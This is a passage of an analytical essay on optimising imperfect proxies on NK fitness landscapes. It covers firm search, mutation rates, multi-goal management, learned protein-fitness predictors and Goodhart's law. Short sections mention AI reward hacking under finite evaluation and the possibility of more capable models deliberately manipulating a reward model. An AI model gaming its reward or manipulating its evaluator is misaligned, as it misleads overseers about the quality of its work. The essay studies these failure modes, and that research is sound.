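Baumann describes the same trade-off in the larger simulations. An impatient firm quickly learns about the strings around its starting point and climbs a nearby peak, so where it ends up depends largely on where it started. A moderately patient firm can cross a valley to the foot of a better peak, and it stays close to the best string it has found because it regularly returns to it. A very patient firm rarely returns. It drifts until it happens to know some neighbourhood well enough to climb. By then it is usually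 in an average part of the landscape, so it settles on an average peak.

This effect occurs only when decisions interact. At K = 0 the only peak is the best string, so every firm that reaches a peak ends there, whatever its patience. With more interactions, patience matters more, and a moderate level gives the best final result. But after only 40 periods, low patience was best at every K. On fully random landscapes with 4 to 10 sites, the best level of patience rose with the number of sites, but too much patience still lowered performance. The result also held when firms could change two decisions at once.

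On fully random landscapes with N = 8, prior knowledge of the strings' fitness helped firms in the short run, but in the long run firms that knew little and had moderate patience did better. Their mistakes moved them off low peaks that a well-informed firm would not have left. A firm that knows the fitness of every string never moves to a worse one, so it makes an ordinary uphill walk and its patience has no effect.

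### Going back at the end

Baumann's firms remember the best string they have found and return to it if their patience runs out. But if they reach a local peak first, they stay there, even if they remember a better string. Baumann justifies this by organisational inertia, arguing that a firm faces a high cost in giving up a position that it knows no small change will improve. This assumption is plausible for many firms, but the harm from high patience depends on it.

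If a firm at the end of its search could return without penalty to the best string it had tried, more trials could never lower its final fitness, because the best recorded result cannot get worse. In the three-site example, the firm would return to 111 and finish at 0.867.

This guarantee covers a single firm that searches for longer. It doesn't prove that a patient firm finds a better string than an impatient one, because the two firms try different strings. On a fully random landscape, though, only the number of strings a firm tries matters. The best of m strings out of the 256 possible ones has an average rank of 257/(m + 1), counting from the top, which is about fifth after 50 strings and between second and third after 100. A typical local peak is the best of only nine strings, so its average rank is about 26th. A firm that drifted through 100 strings and then went back to the best would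 therefore do much better than one that settled on a typical peak. This calculation isn't exact on smoother landscapes, but even there, high patience would do harm only if wider exploration steered firms away from good strings.

Returning to an earlier version is easier in some settings than in others. Baumann contrasts a software designer, who can easily restore an old version, with a firm that regrets an acquisition. Developers of language models are closer to the software designer, since they can keep saved copies of the model (checkpoints). But a searcher also needs to know which earlier version was best, and Baumann's firms know this because they observe true performance without error.

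### Mutation rates that are too high

Evolving populations can lose good strings as well. Campos, Adami and Wilke, in *Optimal adaptive performance and delocalization in NK fitness landscapes*, simulated populations of 1,000 strings with N = 32 and K = 8. In each time step 500 strings reproduce, and fitter strings are more likely to be among them. Each site of a new copy mutates with probability u. A third of the enlarged population, picked at random, then dies. The results after 20,000 steps, averaged over 50 runs, depended on the mutation rate:

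| Mutation rate u | Copies without any mutation, (1 − u)^32 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 97% | highest mean fitness |
| 0.005 | 85% | highest maximum fitness |
| 0.01 | 72% | population leaves its peak and moves among nearby peaks |
| 0.1 | 3% | mean fitness of 0.5, as for random strings |

Too little mutation also hurt performance. At u = 0.00001, the population improved so slowly that it was still below the average local peak after 20,000 steps. At the best rates, its mean and maximum fitness were both above that level, because some mutants crossed valleys that would have stopped an uphill walk.

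Campos and colleagues call the change near u = 0.01 delocalisation. They tracked it with the consensus string, which has the most common state at each site. In populations of 5,000, the consensus string either fell to 1 or 2% of the population (50 to 100 copies) or disappeared. Chance can eliminate so few copies, and Campos and colleagues attribute the transition to the population's limited size. The damage at this stage is modest because the population keeps finding other peaks of similar height. At u = 0.1, mutation destroys good strings faster than selection can multiply them, and fitness no longer influences the population.

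In simulations with N = 64, the best mutation rate depended on how long evolution continued. Rates above the optimum produced faster progress for the first 1,000 to 2,000 steps but lower mean fitness later. The results were very similar for K = 2, 4, 8 and 16, so ruggedness doesn't seem to be why too much mutation is harmful, though it does explain why a population needs some mutation to escape low peaks.

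An engineer using simulated evolution to find one good design could limit the damage by keeping a record of the best string. Even at u = 0.1, the population produces 10 million copies in 20,000 steps. The best of 10 million random strings of this length would have a fitness of roughly 0.75, which is higher than the 0.71 that Kauffman and Weinberger's uphill walks reached on longer strings with the same K. A natural population keeps no such record, and Campos and colleagues argue that its long-term success depends on its mean fitness.

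### Departments that filter what they find

*When exploration backfires* (Siggelkow and Rivkin, 2006) models another way exploration can backfire, in which a firm as a whole may explore less when its departments explore more. *Organizing to Strategize in the Face of Interactions* (Rivkin and Siggelkow, 2006) explains how this happens in a firm with eight decisions that all affect one another, split evenly between two departments. In every period, each department's manager examines between one and four single-decision changes and ranks them, together with the status quo, by the average contribution of the department's own decisions. The manager sends the top two to the chief executive, who compares the possible combinations by the fitness of the whole firm and adopts the best one if it improves on the status quo.

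Average performance over 1,000 landscapes fell as the number of changes each manager examined rose from one to four. A manager who examined a single change had to send it to the chief executive along with the status quo, whether or not it suited the department, so over time the chief executive saw every possible change. A manager who examined all four sent the same two favourites every time until the firm adopted a new string, so the chief executive never saw the others, even if one of them would have helped the firm. Over 200 periods, firms whose managers examined one change adopted about twice as many different strings as firms whose managers examined four.

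Rivkin and Siggelkow note that performance can peak at an intermediate amount of departmental exploration, although it always falls when the amount becomes very high. The harm disappears if decisions in one department don't affect the other, or if managers must forward everything they examine. They also describe an American industrial computing company that made its departments cut their lists of innovative projects by 33%, after which the rate of new product introductions rose by 150%. The case fits the model, but one company's experience is weak evidence that the cuts caused the increase.

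These firms need to see more of the options their managers have already examined. A record of past results would not help them. The chief executive never accepts a loss, so the current string is always the best one the firm has adopted.

### Losses without a proxy

In each of these simulations, greater exploration also changes which options the searcher keeps or considers. With high patience, the searcher rarely returns to a good string. Frequent mutation breaks up good strings, and thorough departmental search gives managers more opportunity to filter options. The comparisons are between search rules, so they don't show that running the same rule for longer lowers performance.

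None of the three depends on replacing the true objective with a proxy. The one with departments comes closest to using a proxy, because departments judge options by their own contributions, which are only part of the firm's fitness. But this partial score only determines which options reach the chief executive, who checks their true value before adopting any. It can therefore block an improvement but cannot make the firm accept a loss.

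Rivkin and Siggelkow also simulated firms without this check. For the first 50 periods, each department adopted any change it found that raised its own contributions. After that, one management controlled all eight decisions and accepted only changes that benefited the whole firm. From a random starting point, these firms ended higher than firms under one management throughout, because the conflict between departments drove them off low peaks. They ended lower when they started close to the best string, because departments pursuing their own scores moved the firm away from a good position and the later uphill search did not fully make up for the loss.

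## An NK simulation that rewards one goal out of several

Rivkin and Siggelkow's departments pursued their own scores for only part of each run, but in Ethiraj and Levinthal's *Hoping for A to Z While Rewarding Only A* (2009), firms can pursue a partial score to the end. These simulated firms have several goals, such as market share, profitability and customer satisfaction, and true performance is the average across all of them. Managers never use that average to make decisions. If they follow just one goal, that goal is a proxy for true performance that covers only part of it. With four or eight goals, firms that followed one goal did better than firms that tried to satisfy all of them.

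The economist Michael Jensen had argued that managers with several goals cannot make reasoned decisions, but Marshall Meyer, who studied performance measurement, had found that firms commonly track fifty to sixty top-level measures. Ethiraj and Levinthal wanted to reconcile Jensen's argument with Meyer's finding.

### Several landscapes under one string

Each firm makes 24 yes-or-no decisions, six in each of four departments. There are either no interdependencies between decisions or 120, an average of five per decision (K = 5). The number of goals, G, ranges from one to eight. Each goal has its own random tables, so with eight goals, the same 24 decisions set a firm's position on eight independent NK landscapes, and changing one decision affects all eight.

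In each period the firm flips one decision at random and keeps the change only if performance improves on every active goal, so managers cannot offset a small loss on one goal against a large gain on another. Ethiraj and Levinthal defend this assumption with evidence that people struggle to combine even different categories of household spending. They simulated each firm for 250 periods and averaged the results over 250 runs.

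### Why eight goals stop all progress

Firms without interdependencies ended with performance of about 0.66 with one goal and 0.58 with two. With eight goals, they did not improve on their starting level of 0.5. Ethiraj and Levinthal call this a performance freeze, which occurs because managers reject nearly every change.

A short calculation reproduces these figures. With one goal, each decision ends in the better of its two states, which contributes 2/3 on average. With two goals, there is an even chance that the same state is better for both. If so, the decision ends in that state and contributes 2/3 to each goal. Otherwise any change hurts one of the goals, so the decision stays in its random starting state and contributes 1/2 on average. The expected result is halfway between 2/3 and 1/2, or 0.583. With G goals, one state is better on all of them with probability 2 × (1/2)^G, and the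 expected final average is

1/2 + (1/6) · 2 · (1/2)^G.

At G = 8 this is 0.501. Each decision has only a 1 in 256 chance of starting in a state that is worse on all eight goals, so about 91% of firms have no acceptable change among their 24 decisions.

Firms with 120 interdependencies did slightly better than firms with none when they had one, two or four goals, but they still made no progress with eight. Ethiraj and Levinthal suggest that interdependencies move firms off inferior peaks. That cannot explain the improvement with a single goal, because a firm without interdependencies has only one peak. A more likely reason is that a higher K comes with larger tables, whose best entries are higher.

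Larger steps didn't help either. Ethiraj and Levinthal let managers change a quarter of the decisions at once every 25 periods, and the results held. A random jump from an average starting string passes eight independent tests about once in 256 attempts, and each firm had only about ten attempts.

*Pareto Local Optima of Multiobjective NK-Landscapes with Correlated Objectives* (Verel, Liefooghe and colleagues, 2012) found the same obstacle by counting the strings at which such a search stops. On landscapes with N = 18, K = 4 and two goals, the search could stop at an average of 82,093 strings (31% of all strings) when the correlation between the goals was −0.9, and at 672 (0.3%) when it was +0.9. With five negatively correlated goals, almost every string was a stopping point.

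### What following a single goal achieves

Suppose a firm without interdependencies has G goals but its managers follow only one. That goal rises to about 0.66. The other G − 1 goals have their own random tables, which play no part in the managers' choices, so they stay at 0.5 on average. The expected average across all goals is therefore

[0.66 + (G − 1) · 0.5] / G = 0.5 + 0.16/G.

The gain shrinks as the number of ignored goals grows, but it never becomes negative. Using the exact value of 2/3 for the goal that managers follow, the expected results compare as follows:

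| Number of goals | Every goal must improve | Managers follow one goal | Managers follow the sum of all goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| 2 | 0.583 | 0.583 | 0.617 |
| 4 | 0.521 | 0.542 | 0.582 |
| 8 | 0.501 | 0.521 | 0.558 |

With two goals, following one of them is no better on average than requiring both to improve. With four or eight goals it is better, because requiring every goal to improve rules out many changes that would raise the average across goals. From a random start with eight goals, about half of all possible changes would raise that average, but only one in 256 would improve every goal. A manager who follows one goal accepts half of all possible changes, including many that lower the average, but the accepted changes raise it on balance.

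The last column shows managers who can add up their goals and so search on the true objective. They do best whenever there is more than one goal. Ethiraj and Levinthal acknowledge that the problem would be trivial for such managers and that much of their result would not hold. The incomplete proxy therefore outperforms only a rule that rejects any change that worsens any goal, not search on the true objective.

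The argument about the ignored goals still holds when decisions interact. The managers' route depends only on the tables of the goal they follow, so every string they visit is random with respect to the other goals and has an expected score of 0.5 on them, no matter how long the managers search. More search on the proxy therefore cannot lower expected true performance below its starting level in this model, however rugged the landscapes are.

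The guarantee applies only to the average over many firms. With eight goals and no interdependencies, roughly 15% of firms that follow one goal would end with a lower average across the eight goals than they started with, because the seven ignored goals can fall by chance.

Ethiraj and Levinthal ran their own single-goal experiments with 120 interdependencies, 90 of them within departments. Firms that followed one goal again beat firms that had to satisfy four or eight, but their lead shrank as the number of ignored goals grew. Firms facing all goals at once tested each change on the performance of the whole firm, whereas a department following a single goal kept any change that raised its own contributions to that goal. The comparison therefore mixes the effect of following fewer goals with the effect of using a different test. The calculation above has no interdependencies, so the two tests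 always agree and the calculation isolates the benefit of following fewer goals.

Following two, three or four goals out of eight gave slightly lower performance than following one, though the differences were not statistically significant. The same calculation gives 0.521 for one or two goals, 0.516 for three and 0.510 for four.

### Dividing and rotating the goals

Ethiraj and Levinthal also gave each department different goals, one each when there were four goals and two each when there were eight. In both cases the firm escaped the freeze, and average performance rose even though a department's changes sometimes hurt another department's goals.

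With four goals, this worked about as well as having the whole firm follow one goal. With eight, it worked better, and Ethiraj and Levinthal attribute the advantage to covering every goal. That explanation seems incomplete, because a gain on any goal counts equally towards the average. Without interdependencies, both methods give 0.521, so the advantage probably depends on how decisions interact.

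In a third arrangement, the whole firm pursues one goal at a time. Ethiraj and Levinthal cite the Japanese manufacturer Komatsu, which concentrated on quality in the early 1960s, then on cost, and then on international expansion. Their simulated firms switched goals every 63 periods if they had four goals and every 32 if they had eight. Performance again ended above the frozen level, but by a smaller margin with eight goals, because a firm making 32 random proposals never tries changing about a quarter of its 24 decisions.

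With four goals, average performance fell sharply when firms switched to a new goal at period 63. By then a firm had reached a peak for the old goal, and searching for improvements on the new one moved it off that peak. Here more search lowered true performance within a run because the proxy had changed.

Interactions between decisions make this fall possible. Without them, the old goal loses on average exactly what the new goal gains. With five interdependencies per decision, each of the first changes accepted after a switch replaces about six contributions to the old goal. Those contributions drop from around 0.7 to 0.5 each, a total loss of about 1.2, while the corresponding contributions to the new goal rise by only about 0.8 in total.

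Switching goals can work better after search has stalled. *Search Heuristics Under Multiple Objectives* (Albert and Csaszar, 2026) simulates firms with a financial goal and a social goal, each with its own NK landscape. Firms that pursued one goal until they got stuck and then switched to the other often earned at least as much profit as firms that pursued profit alone, and their social performance also improved. Pursuing the social goal moved them off poor peaks in the financial landscape.

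### The assumptions that protect the average

The single-goal result depends on a random starting point. The ignored goals start at 0.5, and undirected change leaves them there, so their scores don't fall. If a firm starts with a string that is already good on every goal, searching on only one goal can lower its scores on the others.

It also helps that the goals are independent. If every pair of goals has the same correlation ρ, raising the followed goal by one point changes each of the others by roughly ρ points. The average then changes by about

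[1 + (G − 1)ρ] / G,

which is negative only if ρ is below −1/(G − 1). But as Verel and colleagues note, G goals cannot all be that negatively correlated with one another. The average can fall if the correlations are uneven. With three goals, suppose the followed goal has a correlation of −0.6 with each of the others, which tend to rise and fall together. Each point gained on the followed goal then lowers the average by about 0.07.

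Ethiraj and Levinthal checked for this by sorting their runs by the small chance correlations. Following a single goal was the best strategy when the correlations were positive. When they were negative, following a single goal hurt the other goals and rotation did better, although all the strategies still beat the freeze.

Finally, the advantage of rewarding one goal over pursuing every goal depends on managers being unable to trade one goal off against another. This is plausible when people face a long list of unlike measures, but less so when the list is short. *Moving from Purpose to Objectives to Performance* (Durand and Munro-Clark, 2026) reports that the advantage of a common purpose appears only in firms with fewer than five objectives, because the comparisons become too complex with five or more.

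### The older case against partial rewards

Ethiraj and Levinthal's title plays on Kerr's well-known 1975 management article, *On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B* (updated as Kerr, 1995). Kerr argues that people find out which activities earn rewards and do those, often neglecting almost everything else. Universities, for example, hope for good teaching but reward research, so professors sensibly put their time into research. Kerr also describes an insurer that judged the accuracy of its claims staff by counting complaints and returned cheques. Customers complained about underpayments but seldom about overpayments, so new staff soon learned to pay when in doubt.

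Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, turned this kind of argument into a mathematical model. In their main version, a worker divides a single supply of attention among several tasks and is willing to work up to a certain number of hours without extra pay. In one example, a homeowner can measure a building contractor's speed but not the contractor's care and attention to detail. Without care, the job is worth nothing, however quickly it is finished.

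On a fixed wage, the contractor is indifferent between the two tasks and will divide the hours as the homeowner asks. If the homeowner adds any bonus for speed, an hour spent on speed earns more than an hour spent on care, so the contractor spends every hour on speed. Suppose the contractor works eight hours, and the value of the job is the hours of care multiplied by the hours of speed. With a fixed wage and four hours on each task, the value is 16. With a small bonus for speed, the contractor spends no time on care and the value is zero. Holmstrom and Milgrom proved that a fixed wage is best in this situation, even if the contractor is willing to bear financial risk.

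This result contradicts Ethiraj and Levinthal's because it reverses the assumptions that keep the average from falling in their model. The contractor on a fixed wage already divides the hours well, so changing that division can make the outcome worse. More attention to speed also directly reduces attention to care, whereas a change that raises one goal in the NK model is as likely to help another goal as to hurt it.

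Ethiraj and Levinthal object that such models tie each activity to one goal, when real decisions often affect many. This weakens Holmstrom and Milgrom's advice to give measurable and unmeasurable tasks to different workers, since a manager cannot assign the effects of a single decision to different people. But it does little to weaken their warning that tasks compete for a worker's attention. A salesperson who spends the day finding new customers has less time for existing ones, even if each sales call also affects several goals.

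Researchers have made the same argument about AI training. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) warns that concentrating on a measurable task may worsen performance on an unmeasurable one. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, model an AI system that divides a fixed budget of effort among several dimensions of quality, only some of which its evaluation covers. They prove that the system's output is worth less than the best the budget allows, and they argue that the system puts too little effort into the dimensions that the evaluation misses. But the proof does not establish over-optimisation, because a system can fall short of the best possible output and still be better than it was before training.

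Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) reach a stronger conclusion in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. They also assume limited resources and a proxy that omits some of what people value, and they identify the exact conditions under which optimising any such proxy indefinitely makes overall value arbitrarily low.

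## Climbing a learned model of a protein's fitness landscape

In the simulations so far, modellers built each proxy by hand from a known part of true performance. Protein engineers, like developers of language models, often use a proxy that a neural network has learned from data, but they can check the results in a laboratory. A protein is a chain of amino acids of 20 kinds, so it resembles an NK string with 20 possible states per site. Its fitness is whatever the engineer wants from it, such as brightness or strong binding to another molecule. The search usually starts from the wild type, the protein's natural form, which already works well.

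Protein landscapes are epistatic. Sandhu, Chen and colleagues explain in *Computational and Experimental Exploration of Protein Fitness Landscapes* (2024) that amino acids that touch one another can determine function jointly, and that mutations can also interact indirectly through the protein's stability. However, the landscapes may be only mildly rugged. In the review *How far can you go?* (2026), Kell and Roberts cite estimates of K between 1 and 3 for protein folding, far below the roughly 40 that Kauffman and Weinberger inferred for antibodies. Uphill walks on NK landscapes reach the highest fitness when K is about this low, so errors in the learned score may matter more here than getting stuck on low peaks.

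### Designs with up to 50 mutations

Fahlberg, Freschlin and colleagues (2023), in *Neural network extrapolation to distant regions of the protein fitness landscape*, tested how far a search can follow such a score. They used GB1, a 56-amino-acid piece of a bacterial protein that binds the antibody IgG. Their training data came from binding measurements of nearly all variants with one or two mutations, about half a million in total. There are roughly 9 trillion variants with five mutations and 2 × 10^23 with ten.

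The team compared four kinds of network. The linear model adds up a separate effect for each mutation, while the fully connected network can also represent interactions between mutations. The convolutional network applies the same filters along the whole chain, and the graph network also uses the protein's folded structure. The team also built two ensembles from 100 convolutional networks that differed only in their random starting weights. One outputs the median prediction, and the other outputs the fifth percentile, which about 95 of the 100 networks exceed. Including three single convolutional networks, there were eight predictors in total.

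For each predictor, the team searched for designs with the highest predicted binding at exactly 5, 10, 20, 30, 40 or 50 mutations. They used simulated annealing, which swaps one or more of the current mutations for others at each step. It always accepts a swap that raises the prediction, and accepts one that lowers it by Δ with probability e^(−Δ/T). The temperature T falls from 1,000 to 0.00001 during a run, so the search accepts almost any swap at first and almost only improvements by the end. The team chose 41 varied designs for each predictor and number of mutations, 1,968 in all, and produced them in yeast. They measured whether each protein appeared on the cell surface, which suggests that it folds properly, and whether it bound IgG.

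| Mutations | Linear and fully connected networks | Single convolutional and graph networks |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | nearly all bind better than the wild type | designs bind, but fewer beat the wild type |
| 10 | nearly all bind better than the wild type | some bind, few beat the wild type |
| 20 to 50 | most do not bind, and far fewer reach the surface | most do not bind, but many still reach the surface |

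Fahlberg and colleagues then retested 20 interesting designs one at a time. All five with 5 or 10 mutations bound IgG better than the wild type, and all five with 20 mutations bound it less well. The other ten, with 40 or 50 mutations, had reached the cell surface in the earlier screen without binding IgG. In the retest, nine of these had surface levels at least as high as the wild type's, including a 40-mutation design from the graph network with more than twice the wild type's level.

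### A rise followed by a fall

In this experiment, measured binding rises above the wild type's level and then falls below it as the designs move further from the wild type. The wild type binds IgG tightly, so distant designs can lose a lot of binding.

The fall counts as over-optimisation only if the predicted score kept rising. Each search had to make a fixed number of mutations, so a 50-mutation design could have lower predicted binding than a 10-mutation design, and an unrestricted search might not have reached it. For the convolutional networks, at least, the predictions probably kept rising. Fahlberg and colleagues found that these networks gave implausibly extreme values far from the data, and *Biophysics-based protein language models for protein engineering* (2025) contrasts them with a newer model whose predictions level off. The comparison is also between separate searches at different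 distances, not between earlier and later points in one run.

Distant variants chosen by the networks are much more likely to work than random ones. Gonzalez Somermeyer and colleagues, in *Heterogeneity of the GFP fitness landscape and data-driven protein design* (2022), estimate that perhaps only one in 10^11 variants of a green fluorescent protein would work at 48 mutations from the natural form. The harm comes from relying on the networks' predictions so far from a protein that already worked.

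When Fahlberg and colleagues measured binding at different IgG concentrations, even the improved designs from the initial rise had about the same equilibrium affinity as the wild type, though they gave a stronger maximum signal. The researchers suspect that these designs release IgG more slowly and that the training measurements favored slow release. An engineer who wanted higher affinity would have gained less than the screen suggested.

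### How individually helpful mutations add up to a broken protein

Every mutation that the linear and fully connected networks proposed was beneficial on its own, but most of their distant designs failed to reach the cell surface. Fahlberg and colleagues infer that these proteins had unfolded. Sandhu and colleagues describe stability as a buffer that lets a protein absorb some damaging mutations before it loses its shape.

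A simple model, with invented numbers, shows how this can mislead a network trained on single and double mutants. Suppose the folded share of a protein is 1/(1 + e^(−s)), where s is its stability. The wild type has s = 8, and each mutation lowers s by 0.8 but strengthens the folded protein's binding by 10%. A predictor that simply multiplies the 10% gains gives these results, with the wild type at 1:

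| Mutations | Folded share | Predicted binding | Actual binding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99.8% | 1.21 | 1.21 |
| 5 | 98.2% | 1.61 | 1.58 |
| 10 | 50% | 2.59 | 1.30 |
| 20 | 0.03% | 6.73 | 0.002 |

The predictor is almost perfect on its training data, because two mutations barely reduce the share of protein that is folded. An uphill walk that measured actual binding would stop after seven mutations, at 1.79, but nothing in the predictions would stop a search there. This failure requires epistasis, since the same mutation helps a stable protein and ruins a fragile one. The same epistasis affects the walk that measures actual binding, but binding never falls during that walk.

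Many of the distant designs from the convolutional and graph networks still folded but no longer bound IgG. Fahlberg and colleagues point out that most of a protein's amino acids help keep it stable and only a few take part in binding, so most of the harmful mutations in the training data did their damage by disrupting folding. They suggest that these networks learned general rules of folding and gave too little weight to the binding surface. Some of the 40-mutation designs would have been successes if the goal had been only a protein that folds.

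### Ensembles and tests on known variants

The 100 convolutional networks agreed closely on variants with one or two mutations but disagreed increasingly as mutations were added. A search on a single network can therefore exploit a high prediction that comes from its random starting weights. Ensembles are meant to reduce this risk, and researchers use ensembles of reward models for the same purpose. At 5 and 10 mutations, both ensembles did about as well as the linear and fully connected networks and far better than single convolutional networks. The cautious ensemble was the best predictor overall. Its design with 20 mutations was the most distant one that still bound IgG, though much more weakly than the wild type. The ensembles' designs still failed at 30 or more mutations, probably because all 100 networks had the same training data and shared many of their errors.

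A network's accuracy on known variants did not reliably predict how well it designed new ones. Fahlberg and colleagues had the networks rank 121,174 measured variants with four mutations, all at positions that interact strongly. The graph network was the best at finding the true top 100, and the linear model predicted fitness least accurately, yet the linear model did much better than the graph network in the design experiment. The ranking test covers a fixed set of variants close to the training data, whereas a search can go wherever the predictions are highest, even where they are badly wrong.

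The shape of the learned landscape also affects how far a search goes. Annealing runs on the linear model tended to converge on the same designs, while those on the graph network scattered across many peaks. *Inferring protein fitness landscapes from laboratory evolution experiments* (2023) describes an extreme case, in which greedy walks from 1,600 random sequences on a learned landscape for the enzyme DHFR all ended at the same peak, which differed from the wild type at 79 of 186 positions. The single peak may reflect the fitted model as much as the enzyme. A search on such a landscape has no lower peaks to stop it, so it continues to the top even if the predictions there are wrong.

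### NK landscapes as a test for predictors

With real proteins, researchers can rarely tell whether a predictor failed because of ruggedness, sparse data or noisy measurements. NK landscapes let them separate these causes. Mater, Sandhu and Jackson (2020), in *The NK Landscape as a Versatile Benchmark*, used NK and measured protein landscapes to compare how well machine-learning methods predict within and outside the range of the training data, and how well they handle sparse data and epistasis. Ruggedness affected accuracy more than any other factor, including the choice of method. A successor, *Investigating the determinants of performance in machine learning for protein fitness prediction* (2025), adds a test on positions that never varied in the training data. *Navigating and Smoothing Complex Protein Fitness Landscapes for Generative Design* (Jackson, 2026) also reports that ruggedness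 severely limits prediction beyond the training data.

A calculation shows how K and distance combine. Take an NK landscape with 56 sites, the length of GB1, and suppose that an engineer has measured the wild type and every single and double mutant without error. If a design changes no more than two of the K + 1 sites that affect a contribution, the measurements already determine what the change does to the total. If it changes three or more, the contribution is a random number that has never affected any measurement, and no network can predict it. For d mutations at random sites, the share of contributions that the data determine is

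sum over j = 0, 1, 2 of C(K + 1, j) · C(55 − K, d − j) / C(56, d),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. This gives:

| Mutations | K = 1 | K = 2 | K = 4 | K = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100% | 100.0% | 99.7% | 97.5% |
| 10 | 100% | 99.6% | 96.5% | 80.8% |
| 20 | 100% | 95.9% | 76.2% | 30.2% |
| 50 | 100% | 29.3% | 0.7% | 0% |

At K = 1 the data determine the whole landscape at any mutational distance, but at K = 8 they determine less than a third of it at 20 mutations. If GB1 behaved like an NK landscape with K between 1 and 3, half a million good measurements should have been enough to design 20-mutation variants. Most such designs failed, so either the networks learned much less than the data contained or GB1 has interactions that a low K does not capture. Stability is a plausible source of such interactions because it depends on the whole chain at once.

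A learned model does less damage if the search still measures real fitness. In *Code World Models for Parameter Control in Evolutionary Algorithms* (2026), a language model used records of 300 earlier runs to write a program that predicts how likely a change of a given size is to improve an NK string. The program only helps choose how many sites to flip, so a bad prediction wastes a trial but cannot raise a poor string's measured fitness. On 15 landscapes with N = 50 and K = 2, the best strings had an average fitness of 0.739 per site, higher than with any compared method.

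### Work from 2025 and 2026

More recent studies suggest that the kind of training data matters as much as how far a variant is from it. *Machine Learning-Driven Simulations of the SARS-CoV‑2 Fitness Landscape* (2026) compares predictors for the coronavirus. Those trained on about 100,000 variants with many combined mutations also made accurate predictions for omicron strains, which had far more mutations than the training variants. Predictors trained on smaller sets of mainly single mutants did much worse. In the stability example above, measuring variants with ten mutations would have revealed the problem.

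Another remedy is to teach the network some physics by training it on simulated proteins before using any measurements. *Biophysics-based protein language models for protein engineering* does this, then fine-tunes the network on as few as 64 measured variants of a green fluorescent protein. Predicted brightness levelled off as the search added mutations. That removes one reason to keep adding them, though a level prediction can still be wrong. The same work found that models trained on single mutants usually predicted multiple mutants well, with correlations mostly above 0.75. But on most datasets the correlation fell below 0.3 among variants better than the wild type, which are the ones a search is looking for. GB1 was an exception, so Fahlberg and colleagues' success at 5 and 10 mutations may be unusual.

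Some methods restrict the search itself. *ProSpero* (2025) starts from a generative model trained on natural proteins, steers it with a fitness predictor, and retrains the predictor on new measurements after each round. The generative model keeps the search among plausible sequences, much as the reference policy does in language-model training.

Many computational studies cannot show whether such remedies prevent a fall in real function, because they evaluate the results with a second network instead of laboratory experiments. In *A Variational Perspective on Generative Protein Fitness Optimization* (2025), the predictor that guides the search and the network that scores the results have the same architecture, so they may share errors. *Steering Generative Models with Experimental Data for Protein Fitness Optimization* (2025) treats a trained network's output as the true fitness of all 20^15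 variants in its search space. *Generative Models as Adaptive Trust Regions for Discrete Bayesian Optimisation* (2026) acknowledges that high predicted fitness does not establish that a protein would work in an experiment.

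## When climbing an imperfect score lowers the true value: the mathematics

Three sites are enough to reproduce the rise and fall of the protein designs. In this invented landscape, the searcher starts at 000 and can measure only the proxy:

| String | Proxy | Truth | Proxy minus truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | 0.50 | 0.60 | −0.10 |
| 100 | 0.65 | 0.70 | −0.05 |
| 110 | 0.75 | 0.55 | +0.20 |
| 111 | 0.80 | 0.40 | +0.40 |

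The other four strings have proxy scores of 0.45 (010), 0.40 (001), 0.60 (101) and 0.70 (011). At each string on the route, only one neighbour has a higher proxy score, so every uphill rule takes the same three steps. The proxy score rises at each step, but the true value rises once, to 0.70, and then falls to 0.40, well below its starting value.

The walk never gets trapped, because the proxy has a single peak at 111. If 110 had scored 0.64 instead of 0.75, the walk would have been trapped at 100 and ended with the highest true value on the route. Whether real searches behave like this depends on how the proxy's errors are distributed and where the search begins.

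### Goodhart's law and its variants

Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975, about monetary policy, that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once people use it for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern wrote the better-known version, about a measure that becomes a target, in 1997. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms grouped under Goodhart's name.

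In regressional Goodhart, choosing options with high proxy scores also selects for errors that happen to be favourable. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of picking basketball players by height alone. The tallest candidates will probably not be the best players, though they may still be better than average.

Extremal Goodhart occurs when search reaches a region where the old relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is an instrument that reads too low when the wind exceeds its design limit. The three-site walk fails this way after its first step.

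In causal Goodhart, the proxy and the goal are correlated, but changing the proxy doesn't change the goal. For example, a teacher who alters grades raises the scores without improving what pupils have learned. Gao and colleagues apply this to answer length. If long answers are better only because informative answers tend to be long, a policy that learns to write longer answers won't make them more informative.

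In adversarial Goodhart, another agent exploits the measure. The standard example, which may not be true, is that British authorities in India paid for dead cobras and people began breeding them. Gao and colleagues did not expect adversarial Goodhart in their 2022 experiments because their models were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately. They warned that their results might not extend to more capable models.

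Not all of these forms lower the true value. Manheim and Garrabrant consider the regressional form unavoidable but note that the selected options are still better than the unselected ones. *Embedded Agency* calls it the easiest form to counter because Bayesian statistics can correct for the expected error.

### Independent errors and a random start

Suppose the truth is an NK landscape with normally distributed contributions, and the proxy is the truth plus an error. The error is a second NK landscape with mean zero, independent of the first. It has the same K and the same interacting sites, so it is equally rugged, but it can be larger or smaller. The search starts at a random string and sees only the proxy. Let m be the mean fitness, and let

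w = Var(truth) / [Var(truth) + Var(error)].

For a string picked in advance, ordinary regression gives an expected truth of m + w · (proxy − m). But a search picks its final string after comparing many proxy scores, which might favour strings with large errors even more. To check this, split the truth's lead over the mean into w times the proxy's lead and a remainder:

remainder = (1 − w) · (truth − m) − w · error.

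For any two strings, the covariance between the remainder at one and the proxy at the other is proportional to (1 − w) · Var(truth) − w · Var(error), which is zero. Because all these values are jointly normal, zero covariance means independence. The proxy landscape therefore carries no information about the remainder, which averages zero wherever the search stops:

expected truth = m + w · (proxy − m).

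This holds for any K and for any search rule that uses only the proxy. If truth and error vary equally, w is 1/2, so a walk that raises the proxy from 0.50 to 0.70 raises the expected truth from 0.50 to 0.60. More search widens the gap between the proxy and the expected truth, but it does not lower the expected truth. An individual walk can still lower the truth, because a step that raises the proxy by a small amount lowers the truth almost half the time.

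Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, let the truth and the error be correlated. With variances a for the truth and b for the error, and covariance c between them, the fraction for very high proxy scores becomes
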